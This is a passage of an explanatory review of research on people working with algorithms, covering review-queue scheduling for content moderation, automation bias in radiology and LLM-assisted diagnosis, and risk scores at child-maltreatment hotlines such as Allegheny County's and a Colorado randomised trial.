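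Always taking the most valuable post can leave others waiting indefinitely. One remedy that Makhijani and colleagues tested adds a bonus for time spent in the queue:

priority = chance that the case is urgent + *α* × bonus for waiting

With a larger *α*, fewer posts exceeded the promised review time, but urgent posts waited longer. Another remedy is to reserve a share of reviewers' time for less important queues. In the simulations, a strict ranking prevented more harm when reviewers were scarce, while a 60:40 split prevented more when there were enough reviewers to get beyond the top queue.

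Delay also grows very quickly as reviewers approach full capacity. In one simulation, Makhijani and colleagues moved a queue of posts to a review centre in Texas that had 1,660 hours of reviewers' time. The move increased the centre's work from 1,601 hours to 1,653, and the average time from a post's arrival to a decision rose from about 3 minutes to 22.

The average wait rose because posts arrive unevenly, and reviewers need spare time to clear the backlog after a busy spell. The move cut that spare time from 59 hours to 7. In the simplest model of a queue, if reviewers are busy for a share *u* of their time, the average wait is proportional to *u* / (1 − *u*). Raising *u* from 96.4% to 99.6% would multiply the wait by about nine, close to the sevenfold rise in the simulation. A manager who judged the centre by how busy its reviewers were would have thought the move was a success.

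### Three linked decisions

Lykouris and Weng combine these considerations in a mathematical model of moderation. When a post arrives, the platform decides whether to keep it up for now (classification) and whether to add it to the review queue (admission). When a reviewer becomes free, the platform chooses the next post to review (scheduling). The reviewer's verdict replaces the platform's initial classification and also becomes training data.

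The platform sees only a post's type, which stands for everything the software can extract from it. Posts of one type still differ. Suppose that half of all text posts are harmful and half are harmless, and that each mistake costs 1 for every period it lasts. Keeping or removing a text post then has an expected loss of 0.5 per period. If 95% of videos are harmful, removing them all has an expected loss of only 0.05. With *r* for the smaller of the two losses and *ℓ* for the number of periods in which people would view the post,

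loss without a review = *r* × *ℓ*

Lykouris and Weng call this the idiosyncrasy loss, because it comes from differences between posts of the same type. More training data can't reduce it. A reviewed post instead has a delay loss of *r* for each period it waits. If the platform doesn't yet know which types are mostly harmful, it also has a classification loss from choosing the wrong default.

To show why simple policies fail, Lykouris and Weng consider a platform where one post arrives per period and the only reviewer takes two periods on average to review a post. At best, the reviewer could rule on half the posts without delay. A platform that never used the reviewer would lose twice as much as in that best case. Sending every post to the reviewer is hardly better, because the queue grows by about half a post per period. Eventually, people have stopped viewing each post by the time it is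 reviewed, so the reviews prevent almost no harm.

Fixed thresholds can fail as well. On some days nearly all posts may fall outside the range for review, which leaves reviewers idle, and on others far too many may fall inside it. The algorithm that Lykouris and Weng propose, BACID, therefore takes the queue into account. It admits a post if

*β* × *r* × *ℓ* ≥ number of posts of the same type already waiting

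where *β* is a constant that controls how readily the platform admits posts. Suppose *β* is 0.01 and people view each post for 5,000 periods. The left side is 25 for the text posts above, so the platform admits a new one as long as no more than 25 are waiting. For videos it is 2.5, so the platform admits one only if there are at most two in the queue. When a reviewer is free, BACID picks the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how quickly reviewers can handle that type, and takes the oldest post.

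### What the algorithm guarantees

Lykouris and Weng compare BACID with an ideal policy that has the same reviewers but no delays. The extra loss has two sources. A small *β* admits too few posts, and the extra loss per period from this is at most about 1/*β*. A large *β* creates long queues. Because BACID stops admitting posts of a type once its queue reaches the limit, the resulting loss is at most about *K* × *β* × *ℓ*, where *K* is the number of types. Leaving out constants,

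extra loss ≤ 1/*β* + *K* × *β* × *ℓ*

The right side is smallest when *β* = 1/√(*Kℓ*), which makes both terms equal to √(*Kℓ*). If people view posts for 100 times as long, the limit on the extra loss grows only tenfold. With no reviews, or with a review for every post, the extra loss can grow a hundredfold. Lykouris and Weng also prove that no fixed rule based on queue length can improve on this square root in every case. The guarantee weakens if the ideal policy can save posts for reviewers who start work later.

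In a simulation of 500,000 periods, the number of reviewers fell from nine to two for a fifth of the time. BACID's extra loss stayed close to zero. Five simpler policies did much worse, including one that adjusted to the number of posts and reviewers but not to the queue.

In practice, the platform does not know in advance how harmful each type of post is on average. It has to learn this from reviewers, who see only the posts it sends them, so the selective labels problem arises again. A standard remedy is optimism, or assuming that reviewing an unfamiliar type is as valuable as the data allow. Lykouris and Weng show that this can fail here. In their example, videos start arriving when many text posts are already waiting for review. The text queue stays longer, so reviewers always work on text. Because no videos are reviewed, the platform never learns that 95% of them are harmful and leaves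 them all up. In a simulation, reviewers saw none of the roughly 38,000 videos.

The solution is a second queue for posts of a type the platform is unsure how to classify. It holds one post at a time, which reviewers take first. The review may have little effect on the post itself, but it improves decisions on thousands of later ones. For platforms with too many types to count, another version of the algorithm learns from features that posts share and groups posts by how long they take to review.

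The model relies on strong assumptions: reviewers are always right, a post does the same harm in every period, and the platform knows in advance how long people will view it. The last two are clearly false for viral posts. The results therefore support taking the review queue into account and exploring unfamiliar content more strongly than they support using this exact formula.

Lykouris and Weng also describe a deployed method that Meta published in 2022. It removed unambiguous violations automatically and combined the scores of several models to find other posts for review. One version kept all available posts in a single pool and used predicted views and severity to choose one whenever a reviewer was free. It also used optimistic estimates when scores were uncertain, so it could in principle have had the same blind spot as the simulated platform.

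### Sending moderators the uncertain comments

Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, compared two ways of choosing comments for review. The common way was to send the comments with the highest toxicity scores. The alternative was to send those with the highest uncertainty, *p* × (1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for a score of 50% but only 0.09 for a score of 90%. The model decided all the other comments. If *a* is the share of comments that moderators review,

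accuracy together = model's accuracy + *a* × share of reviewed comments that the model had wrong

A model that classifies 92% of comments correctly would reach 96% accuracy if moderators reviewed 10% of the comments, found that the model was wrong on 40% of those, and corrected the errors.

The researchers trained models on discussions between Wikipedia editors and tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from about 50 news sites. When they chose comments for review based on the model's uncertainty, the share of reviews that corrected an error rose by more than 30 percentage points. On the Wikipedia comments, changing the review strategy helped more than any change they made to the model.

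The advantage of choosing by uncertainty shrank as moderators reviewed more comments. When they could review a large share, choosing by toxicity corrected more errors per review, because the models wrongly flagged harmless comments more often than they missed toxic ones. On the news sites, where only about 2.5% of comments were toxic, choosing by toxicity pulled ahead at a smaller review share. But choosing by uncertainty still scored better on a measure of overall ranking ability, even at high review shares.

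The moderators in this study were simulated and never made mistakes, so real gains would be smaller. Choosing comments for review by the model's uncertainty also misses confident errors. Kivlichan and colleagues give the example of reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves and which a model may confidently label as toxic. The models' AUC fell from about 0.97 on Wikipedia to between 0.77 and 0.80 on the news sites, so confident errors may be common when a platform uses a model on unfamiliar text.

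The better choice also depends on what happens to comments that nobody reviews. If the model removes the obviously toxic ones by itself, moderators can concentrate on the uncertain ones. But if only a person may remove a comment and moderators review only uncertain cases, the worst comments stay up. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest that moderators in that situation review a mixture of uncertain and obviously toxic comments.

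### Rules about when to trust the model

Moderators can also decide in advance which of a model's decisions to trust. On Reddit, volunteers already write keyword rules for a program called AutoModerator, which deletes or reports every comment that contains a certain word. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) tested combining such rules with a model. The system reports a comment only if it contains one of the chosen words and the model predicts that it is toxic. For example, "you" is too common a word for a keyword rule alone, but the model was good at telling when it was part of a personal attack.

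The researchers asked 240 crowdworkers to write at least 10 rules each. Some worked with comments from Wikipedia, which resembled the model's training data, and others with comments from Reddit, which did not. In both groups, combining the rules with the model raised the share of reported comments that were toxic, compared with using the model alone. The combination also did better than plain keyword rules on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit, where the model was too weak. Even among the Reddit comments that the model scored above 93%, about two in five were not toxic.

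Showing people which words had influenced the model helped them write rules faster but did not make the rules more accurate. On Reddit, a list of the model's most influential words made the set of rules less precise, apparently because people copied words from the list that were also common in harmless comments.

The experiment mainly measured how reliable the reports were. Nobody would act on a toxic comment that contained none of the chosen words, so the method suits a small community with few moderators better than a platform that needs to find rare and serious violations. Lai and colleagues also mention trying a version of their model in a real Reddit community, where the moderators asked them to shut it down because of the false positives.

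### Marking suspect stretches of video

A reviewer may not have time to watch all of a long video. In *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (2022), Deodhar, Ma and colleagues tested hints that showed reviewers where to look. The reviewers, who regularly moderated videos for Google, had to find the exact stretch that broke a rule and pick the right rule from hundreds. The first version of the hints displayed a model's scores as a line graph under the video. The second marked stretches that reviewers could accept or reject. For online shopping videos, *VideoModerator* (2021) describes a similar timeline that also links to suspicious words in the audio.

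Two ordinary reviewers judged each video, and the researchers treated an expert's decision as correct. The experts had no productivity targets and could watch more thoroughly. The table gives relative changes for a sample of ordinary traffic.

| Comparison | Share of removals that were right | Share of violations found |
|---|---|---|
| Line graphs compared with no hints | +9.8% | +1.4% |
| Marked stretches added to the graphs | +10.0% | +5.6% |

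The graphs cut review time by 14% for violating videos longer than 10 minutes and by 20% for those longer than 30 minutes. Adding the marked stretches increased review time by 3%, but reviewers identified 24% more violating stretches per video. Part of the gain came from wider coverage, since the marks covered 18 rules and the graphs covered only seven.

Reviewers don't seem to have accepted the model's hints blindly. They accepted 35% of the marked stretches, although the researchers had set the model so that at least 40% would be correct. More than half of the violating stretches that reviewers submitted did not overlap with any hint, which suggests that they kept looking elsewhere too. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and the researchers worked for the company that built the system.

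### When language models do the reviewing

These experiments used much weaker models than the language models that now do a growing share of moderation. A language model can read the written rule along with the post, but it may not give a reliable probability with its decision, which makes thresholds harder to set. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) addresses this by using a second model to estimate how likely the language model is to be wrong. The system sends posts to a person based on that estimate and on practical limits such as cost, and the paper finds this division of work cost-effective.

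*Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) goes beyond decisions about single posts and treats moderation as a feedback loop, in which the platform measures the effect of its actions and adjusts them. This approach had the lowest losses in two simulated scenarios and helped the platform recover after a sudden shock. Nobody knows yet whether it would work as well on a real platform, where harm is hard to measure.

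In Meta's internal tests, language models made fewer errors than the company's reviewers. This result undermines the assumption, shared by Lykouris and Weng's model and Kivlichan and colleagues' experiment, that a person's verdict is always right. If the tests are accurate, a language model's uncertainty alone is not a good reason to send a post to a person. An average over all posts also can't show which kinds of posts people still judge better.

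Posts that depend on context are one likely candidate. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, the model wrongly classified as toxic a comment by a Pakistani gamer who complained about a ban for using a slur against Pakistanis. A current language model might well get this right, but other cases depend on facts outside the post. Makhijani and colleagues give the example of bullying, where the same words can be a joke between friends or part of a campaign against someone.

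Local knowledge can matter in the same way. A reviewer who knows the local language and area may recognise new slang and deliberate misspellings before they appear in any training data. Communities also differ in what they tolerate, so the right decision may depend on the community.

When a platform changes its rules, as with the added rules on Covid vaccine misinformation that Deodhar and colleagues mention, there are no past decisions under the new rule to learn from. A language model can apply a new rule from its text alone, which older models could not, but someone still has to decide what the rule means in cases its writers did not foresee. Those decisions can then guide the model on millions of similar posts, so a few careful rulings may be more useful than many routine reviews.

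Appeals give reviewers the user's explanation, which the model did not have when it first assessed the post. They also point to likely mistakes without anyone searching for them. But the share of appeals that succeed does not measure how many removals were wrong. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 500 of them wrongly. Users appeal 200 removals, including 100 of the wrong ones, and the platform restores those 100 posts. Half of the appeals succeed and the platform reverses 1% of its removals, but 5% of the removals were wrong.

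Figures on how much a platform finds on its own are similarly incomplete. Makhijani and colleagues cite a 2020 report in which Facebook's systems had found about 95% of hate speech before users reported it. That percentage leaves out hate speech that neither the systems nor the users noticed. The same year, Facebook estimated that hate speech made up 0.10 to 0.11% of all content views. This kind of estimate better reflects what users see, but it requires people to review a random sample of content, including posts that nobody has flagged.

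## Overriding the model: do people catch its errors?

An appeal corrects a model's error after the error has taken effect. In a hospital or at a hotline, a reviewer can often stop the error beforehand by overriding the model, or deciding against its recommendation. For example, a hotline screener might close a report that the model rates as high risk. The right to override is useful only if reviewers use it more often when the model is wrong than when it is right.

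Suppose a model makes yes-or-no recommendations on 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer who overrides 20% of the recommendations at random corrects 20 errors and adds 180. A better reviewer, who overrides 60% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones, corrects 60 errors and adds 45. Overrides reduce the total number of errors only when more than half of them are right. If *e* is the model's error rate, *w* the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides and *r* the share of right ones, this means that

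*e* × *w* > (1 − *e*) × *r*

*w* has to be more than nine times *r* if the model is wrong 10% of the time, and more than 49 times *r* if it is wrong 2% of the time.

Automation bias means following a model's recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. It can lead to an error of omission, in which the reviewer fails to act because the model raised no alarm. For example, a hotline worker might close a report about a child in danger because the model's score is low. It can also lead to an error of commission, in which the reviewer acts on a false alarm, such as when a doctor orders a needless biopsy because the software marked a harmless spot.

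Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people disregard an informative model, often after seeing it make a mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite experiments in which people preferred human judgment even when they had clear evidence that the model was more accurate. People relied on a model more when they had some control over its output.

A reviewer may override a model without thinking it is wrong. In the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, a child with a long history of contact with child protection would probably get a high score. But the agency shouldn't investigate if the current call describes nothing that state law counts as abuse or neglect. Closing the report may therefore be right even if the score is a good estimate of the child's long-term risk.

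### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Much of the field evidence on overrides comes from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which Allegheny County introduced at its child protection hotline in August 2016. The first version used demographic details and records of child protection, public welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health for everyone connected with a report. Its developers trained it on all the reports the county recorded between April 2010 and July 2014.

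The tool contained two models. One estimated the chance that the county would place the child outside the home, and the other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again. The tool converted each estimate to a score from 1 to 20, with about 5% of cases at each score. The call worker saw only the highest score across both models and all the children in the report.

If any child had a placement score of 18 or more, the tool also displayed a "mandatory screen-in" flag, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the report. Suppose a report concerns two children. The first has a score of 12 for placement and 19 for a new report, and the second has scores of 15 and 9. The screen displays 19 but no flag, because neither placement score reaches 18.

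*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) describes how call workers, or screeners, used Allegheny County's screening tool. The screener took the call, could look the family up in the county's databases, and entered the details before receiving a score. The call and write-up took 25 to 35 minutes on average. The county has since revised the tool and still uses it. The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as an estimate of how likely a child is to experience harm within two years.

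### Wrong scores on the screen

For its first two and a half years, the tool often displayed the wrong score. Some database queries returned zero when the true value was higher, so a parent with several past contacts with child protection could appear to have none. The county fixed the fault in February 2019. According to Cheng and Chouldechova, the screeners had not known about it.

Showing workers wrong scores on purpose would be unethical, so the glitch gave researchers a rare chance to see how they respond to them. De-Arteaga and colleagues published a first analysis in 2020 and extended it in 2022 with statistical controls for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. They compared each displayed score with a corrected score that the same models later produced from the right inputs. Some of the differences had causes other than the glitch, such as a change in which adult the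 agency regarded as the perpetrator.

The 2022 analysis covers 12,680 reports from the 19 months before the county introduced the tool and 10,946 from the 17 months after. It leaves out reports without a score, families already under investigation and allegations the county must investigate by law. The displayed score was correct for 22% of the later reports, too low for 53% and too high for 24%. The errors in the score were usually small, but their effect on the flags was larger.

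| | Flag displayed | No flag displayed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected score merited a flag | 891 | 1,958 | 2,849 |
| Corrected score did not merit a flag | 41 | 8,056 | 8,097 |

More than two-thirds of the flags that workers should have seen never appeared. Of the flags that did appear, 96% were right.

### What the workers did

Call workers took the tool into account. Before the county introduced it, they screened in 65% of the reports that merited a flag, compared with 77% afterwards. For the other reports, the rate fell from 61% to 49%. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no similar shift between 2015 and the first half of 2016, so a gradual trend is an unlikely explanation. The share of investigations that led to services for the family or to a reopened case rose from 25% to 33%.

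Workers screened in reports that merited a flag at about the same rate whether or not the flag appeared. If they had simply followed the display, they would have closed more of the reports whose flags were missing. Among reports with the same corrected score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was right. These investigations were also more likely to lead to services or a reopened case.

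The 2020 analysis shows the same pattern among reports with similar displayed scores. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of the reports whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigations in the first group led to services, compared with 15% in the second.

The evidence on false alarms is less reassuring. Workers screened in wrongly flagged reports more often than similar unflagged ones, and the resulting investigations led less often to services or a reopened case. This is consistent with automation bias, but there were only 41 wrongly flagged reports, and neither difference was statistically significant by the researchers' own standard.

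In the 2020 analysis, which used a somewhat different set of reports, workers screened in 57% of the wrongly flagged reports and 66% of all flagged reports. They may therefore have rejected wrong flags more often than correct ones, even if some wrong flags still led to needless investigations.

### Did the workers recognise the errors?

De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that the workers made corrective overrides and avoided errors of omission. Their data show that workers did not follow the scores blindly, but it is harder to establish whether they recognised when a score was wrong.

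One difficulty is that the glitch mostly turned positive numbers into zeros, so it was more likely to affect families with a lot on record. De-Arteaga and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error from the case's characteristics, and they suggest that reports scored too low may have been riskier than others with the same corrected score. The workers may have investigated these families because the calls were more alarming, without suspecting that the score was wrong.

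A worker who ignored the score and relied on the call and the records would have produced much the same pattern. The main evidence against this explanation is that workers' decisions changed when the county introduced the tool. But workers screened in reports with missing flags about as often as those with flags, so the flag can't easily explain the change. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most reports with missing flags still had fairly high displayed scores. They also suggest that the tool may have made workers pay more attention to a family's history in general, in which case workers might have used the idea behind the tool more than the score it displayed.

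The corrected score is also only the same models' prediction from better data, and it can still be wrong when a family has few records or a caller has misunderstood something. The study therefore tests whether people can compensate for faulty inputs, which is easier than noticing that a model working as designed is wrong about a case.

De-Arteaga and colleagues checked the decisions against what happened after an investigation, rather than against the score alone. This measure counts whether a family was offered services, but the same agency decides that, and its investigators may give the family's history as much weight as the call workers did. It also counts reopened cases, which only families with an earlier case can have, and the glitch probably affected those families most. The data also can't show how many children in danger were among the reports that workers closed.

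The conditions were also unusually favourable for catching errors. Workers could look up the correct information in their databases, and many had learned to read those records before the tool existed. Even so, they made any corrections one report at a time, without knowing that the system producing the scores was faulty.

### New and experienced screeners

Cheng and Chouldechova tested whether learning the job without the tool protected screeners from wrong scores, in which case those who joined later should have done worse. Using 28,736 reports from December 2016 to December 2019, they compared 11 senior screeners, who had worked at the hotline before the tool arrived, with 16 junior screeners, who had started afterwards, and 49 temporary ones.

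Senior screeners investigated more often than junior screeners at every score, and junior screeners' decisions followed the score slightly more closely. Among otherwise similar reports, each extra point in the score raised the chance of an investigation by 0.8 percentage points for senior screeners and 1.1 for junior ones. Between a score of 1 and a score of 20, that adds up to about 15 percentage points for senior screeners and 21 for junior ones.

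Senior and junior screeners responded to wrong scores in almost the same way. Among unflagged reports with the same displayed score, senior screeners were 14 percentage points more likely to investigate when the score was too low than when it was right, and junior screeners were 15 points more likely. This suggests that access to the records mattered more than experience working without the tool, although the junior screeners may have learned from senior colleagues. The study describes patterns in the decisions and can't show which group made better ones.

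Scores that were too high had much less effect. Across all reports, screeners were only about 4 percentage points less likely to investigate when the score was too high than when it was right. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that these errors are harder to spot, or that staff care more about not missing a child.

Judges in Maryland showed the opposite pattern in a study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite. Some of the sentences recommended to them were wrong because of human error. For violent offences, the judges became more lenient when the recommendation was mistakenly low, but they tended to discount ones that were mistakenly high. People may be better at resisting a recommendation that pushes them towards the error they most want to avoid.

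Screeners' decisions followed the score more closely after the county fixed the glitch. In comparable analyses of reports about Black and white children, each extra point raised the chance of an investigation by 0.6 percentage points during the glitch and 1.9 after it. The screeners may have come to trust a more accurate score, or the score may have agreed better with the records they were already reading.

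### Doctors given wrong advice

In experiments, researchers know the right answer and can choose which advice is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The researchers simulated an AI system that appeared to suggest a grade for each mammogram. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

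| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The inexperienced radiologists rejected about 20% of the correct suggestions and corrected about 20% of the wrong ones, so being able to override the suggestions was of little use. The very experienced radiologists did better, rejecting 18% of the correct suggestions and correcting 46% of the wrong ones. But if those rates held across the 40 mammograms, they would have graded about 71% correctly, barely more than the 70% that the suggestions got right.

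*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to practice because the system was simulated. The system's 30% error rate was also high, and it had just given 10 correct answers in a row. The comparison includes no readings made without the system, so some of the gap between 80% and 20% may come from correct suggestions helping readers rather than wrong ones misleading them.

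In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. In the cases where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. The rate fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each rate comes from only 30 readings, too few to establish that very experienced readers are unaffected by the AI's errors.

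Training in AI doesn't reliably protect doctors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six suggestions. About 70% of participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

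The problem also seems to have persisted with a newer model. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians used a version of ChatGPT-5.1 with errors in three of its six answers. Those who also saw ratings of its accuracy scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not.

In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical language model from Google, and usually caught its hallucinations, meaning invented details. They reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses, a figure that leaves out any they failed to notice. The mistakes were the model's own, and the cardiologists often described them as mild. When they asked AMIE about a mistake, it corrected itself. The cardiologists and the model together made fewer errors overall.

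Automation bias is also hard to measure. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), an experiment with trainee doctors in breast imaging, counts an answer as biased if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. This measure would include wrong answers that trainees would have given without the AI.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) reports that physicians' own answers often stayed the same or got worse after a misleading answer from a model. This result is hard to interpret because getting worse is a sign of automation bias, while keeping a correct diagnosis is the right response. The physicians tended to rate the misleading answers as neutral or poor, so they may have noticed that something was wrong without being able to find the right diagnosis. Showing them the model's reasoning didn't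 reduce the effect of the misleading answers.

### Why hotline workers seem to have done better

The experiments provide stronger evidence than the hotline studies that wrong advice can cause wrong decisions, because the researchers controlled the advice and knew the right answers. The hotline studies better show how people behave at work, where their decisions affect real children and a supervisor may question those decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their decisions. Doctors may check a model's answer less carefully in a written case, where a misdiagnosis harms nobody, than in a clinic.

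Call workers also had more evidence to check the score against, because they had spoken to the caller and could open the correct records. A radiologist has the mammogram, but interpreting it is the hard part of the job, and a confident suggestion can change how a faint shadow looks. Wrong suggestions may have misled the inexperienced radiologists most because they found it hardest to reach a firm judgment of their own.

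The type of recommendation matters too. A radiologist can accept a BI-RADS grade as a complete answer, but a hotline score only estimates the family's long-term risk, and the worker still has to decide whether today's call justifies an investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis or the control of machines, where a person could in principle find the right answer. Research on algorithm aversion has mostly concerned predictions of what people will do, where even a good model is often wrong.

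The size and number of errors also differed. Most wrong scores at the hotline were close to the right ones, so a worker who trusted them would often have made the same decision with the right score. In the ChatGPT trials, half of the suggestions contained an error large enough to change a diagnosis.

Frequent errors in an experiment may make people more suspicious than they would be at work, where a good model might be wrong once in 50 cases. By the second year, the radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' study rejected a much smaller share of the blood clot program's flags than they had at first. An afternoon-long experiment can't show whether people still check carefully after two years of mostly correct advice.

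## What risk scores have done at child maltreatment hotlines

The studies of Allegheny County's wrong scores show how call workers responded to scores, but not whether showing them scores made children safer. To measure that, researchers need a comparison group of families whose workers saw no score. They also need a measure of harm from outside the agency, because what the agency records about a child depends on whether it investigates. Grimon and Mills had both in their Colorado trial.

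### The Colorado trial

From November 2020 to March 2022, the software showed the county's screening teams the score for about half of the households they reviewed, chosen at random, and withheld it for the rest. The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. A household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. When the score was available, the teams wrote it in their notes at least 73% of the time.

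Grimon and Mills then counted the children's visits to hospitals anywhere in the state, starting 30 days after the report. They had chosen in advance six kinds of visit that earlier research links to maltreatment. One kind is avoidable emergency visits, such as those for asthma attacks that proper care might have prevented. The p-value in the table is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect.

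| Hospital visits | Average per child without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injuries | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |

All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the changes had a p-value below 0.05, the usual standard. For injuries, the data fit anything from a fall of about 43% to a rise of 2%. Grimon and Mills also averaged the six into a "harm index", measured in standard deviations, which reflect how much children typically differ. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower with the score (p = 0.046). For comparison, children whom the agency placed in foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations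 higher on the index than the others.

This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak. Grimon and Mills had not decided in advance how to combine the six outcomes, although other methods gave similar results. The current version of the paper also leaves out 544 children whose reports went to overflow meetings where nobody used the tool. However, for 11% of the children in the group with scores, the score was temporarily unavailable when the team tried to look it up. These children did no better than the control group, which supports the view that the scores had a real effect.

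### The same number of investigations, but different children

The teams screened in about 30% of reports with or without the score. They also didn't investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see the score. Whether or not they could see it, a child with a score of 20 was about as likely to be investigated as a child with a low score. The teams may have considered the score without changing their decisions, because the law and the content of the call often settle the decision. The agency also already knew many of the high-scoring families. In the previous year, it had investigated 30% of the children with the highest score.

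The teams that saw scores do seem to have investigated different children. Among children whose reports the teams closed, the harm index was later 0.06 standard deviations lower in the group with scores. Because random assignment made the two groups equally risky at the start, this suggests that the teams with scores investigated more of the endangered children. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited in that group, compared with 6% in the control group. They did not normally know the score, so it gave them no reason to look harder.

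Notes from the meetings may help explain the reduction in harm. When teams had the score, they more often mentioned siblings and custody, and more often used words about timing, such as "new" or "prior". Both changes were small, about 4 percentage points. The reduction came almost entirely from difficult reports, such as those the teams discussed for at least 15 minutes or described as unclear.

Grimon and Mills suggest that with the score, teams didn't have to add up a family's history themselves and could focus more on what had changed. Suppose two children both score 17, but one family's troubles ended years ago, while in the other a parent has just started drinking again. The score doesn't distinguish between them, but seeing it can prompt the team to ask whether today's call describes something new. Grimon and Mills can't rule out that any number on the screen would have had the same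 effect by reminding people to think about the past.

### Estimating what the model would have done alone

The trial had no group in which the model made the decisions, so Grimon and Mills used the control group to estimate what would have happened if it had. They ranked the children by score and assumed that the model would select the top 30% for investigation, the same share that the teams investigated. They then compared each of these decisions with the team's.

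| Team's actual decision | Model's decision | Assumed harm if the model had decided |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | As recorded |
| Close | Close | As recorded |
| Investigate | Close | As recorded |
| Close | Investigate | As recorded, minus the benefit of an investigation |

The third row favours the model because it assumes that a child whom the team investigated would have been just as well off without the investigation. Closing the report therefore doesn't count against the model. For the fourth row, Grimon and Mills had to guess how much an investigation helps, so they tried a wide range of values. If the benefit is 0.5 standard deviations, a child with a recorded harm of 0.8 would have had a harm of 0.3 if investigated.

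Grimon and Mills conclude that the people and the model complemented each other, because teams using the score did better than the model alone if the benefit of an investigation is below 1 standard deviation, which they consider realistic. However, the difference was not statistically significant, and the calculation assumes that an investigation helps every child equally. In addition, the third row is generous to the model only if investigations do no harm. If some damage children's health, closing those reports would have made the children better off than the records show.

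Requiring an investigation for the highest scores might have helped teams that could not see the score, but would have added little for teams that could. Among children who scored 20 but whose reports the teams closed, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams could not see the score and only 0.1 above average when they could (p = 0.07 for the difference).

The comparison applies to this particular model, whose inputs included nothing about the current call. Grimon and Mills also calculated the results of a perfect rule that investigated the 30% of children who later suffered the most harm. This rule outperforms the teams if an investigation reduces harm by more than 0.5 standard deviations, so a model with better information might also outperform them.

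### Scores for supervisors of investigations

After an investigation begins, a supervisor has to decide which cases need closer attention. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a risk score for these supervisors in Northampton County, covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors with access to the score saw it alongside the usual case records.

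Foster placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell. Supervisors therefore acted on high scores much more directly than the Colorado screening teams did. They also had more information, because an investigator can visit the home and interview the family, while a screening team has only a caller's account and old records.

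It is harder to judge whether the children benefited. More foster care placements are a good result only if those children were in serious danger at home. Foster care also separates children from the parents whom people might otherwise have reported, which could explain part of the fall in reports. Grimon and Mills warn that repeat reports are a noisy measure of harm because they depend on who happens to see the child. In Colorado, access to the score had no clear effect on repeat reports, even though hospital visits declined.

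### Morning and afternoon meetings

Two other studies found much smaller effects. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines a large county in the western United States that introduced a similar tool in December 2021. Because of a technical limitation, screening teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones.

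Overall, the score made little difference to how many reports teams screened in. In the most detailed analysis, teams that used it were about 9 percentage points less likely to investigate reports with low or medium scores, and there was no clear change at higher scores. Teams also sent some lower-risk families to an informal assessment instead of a formal investigation. These effects were strongest in the first months and then faded, although teams consulted the score more often over time.

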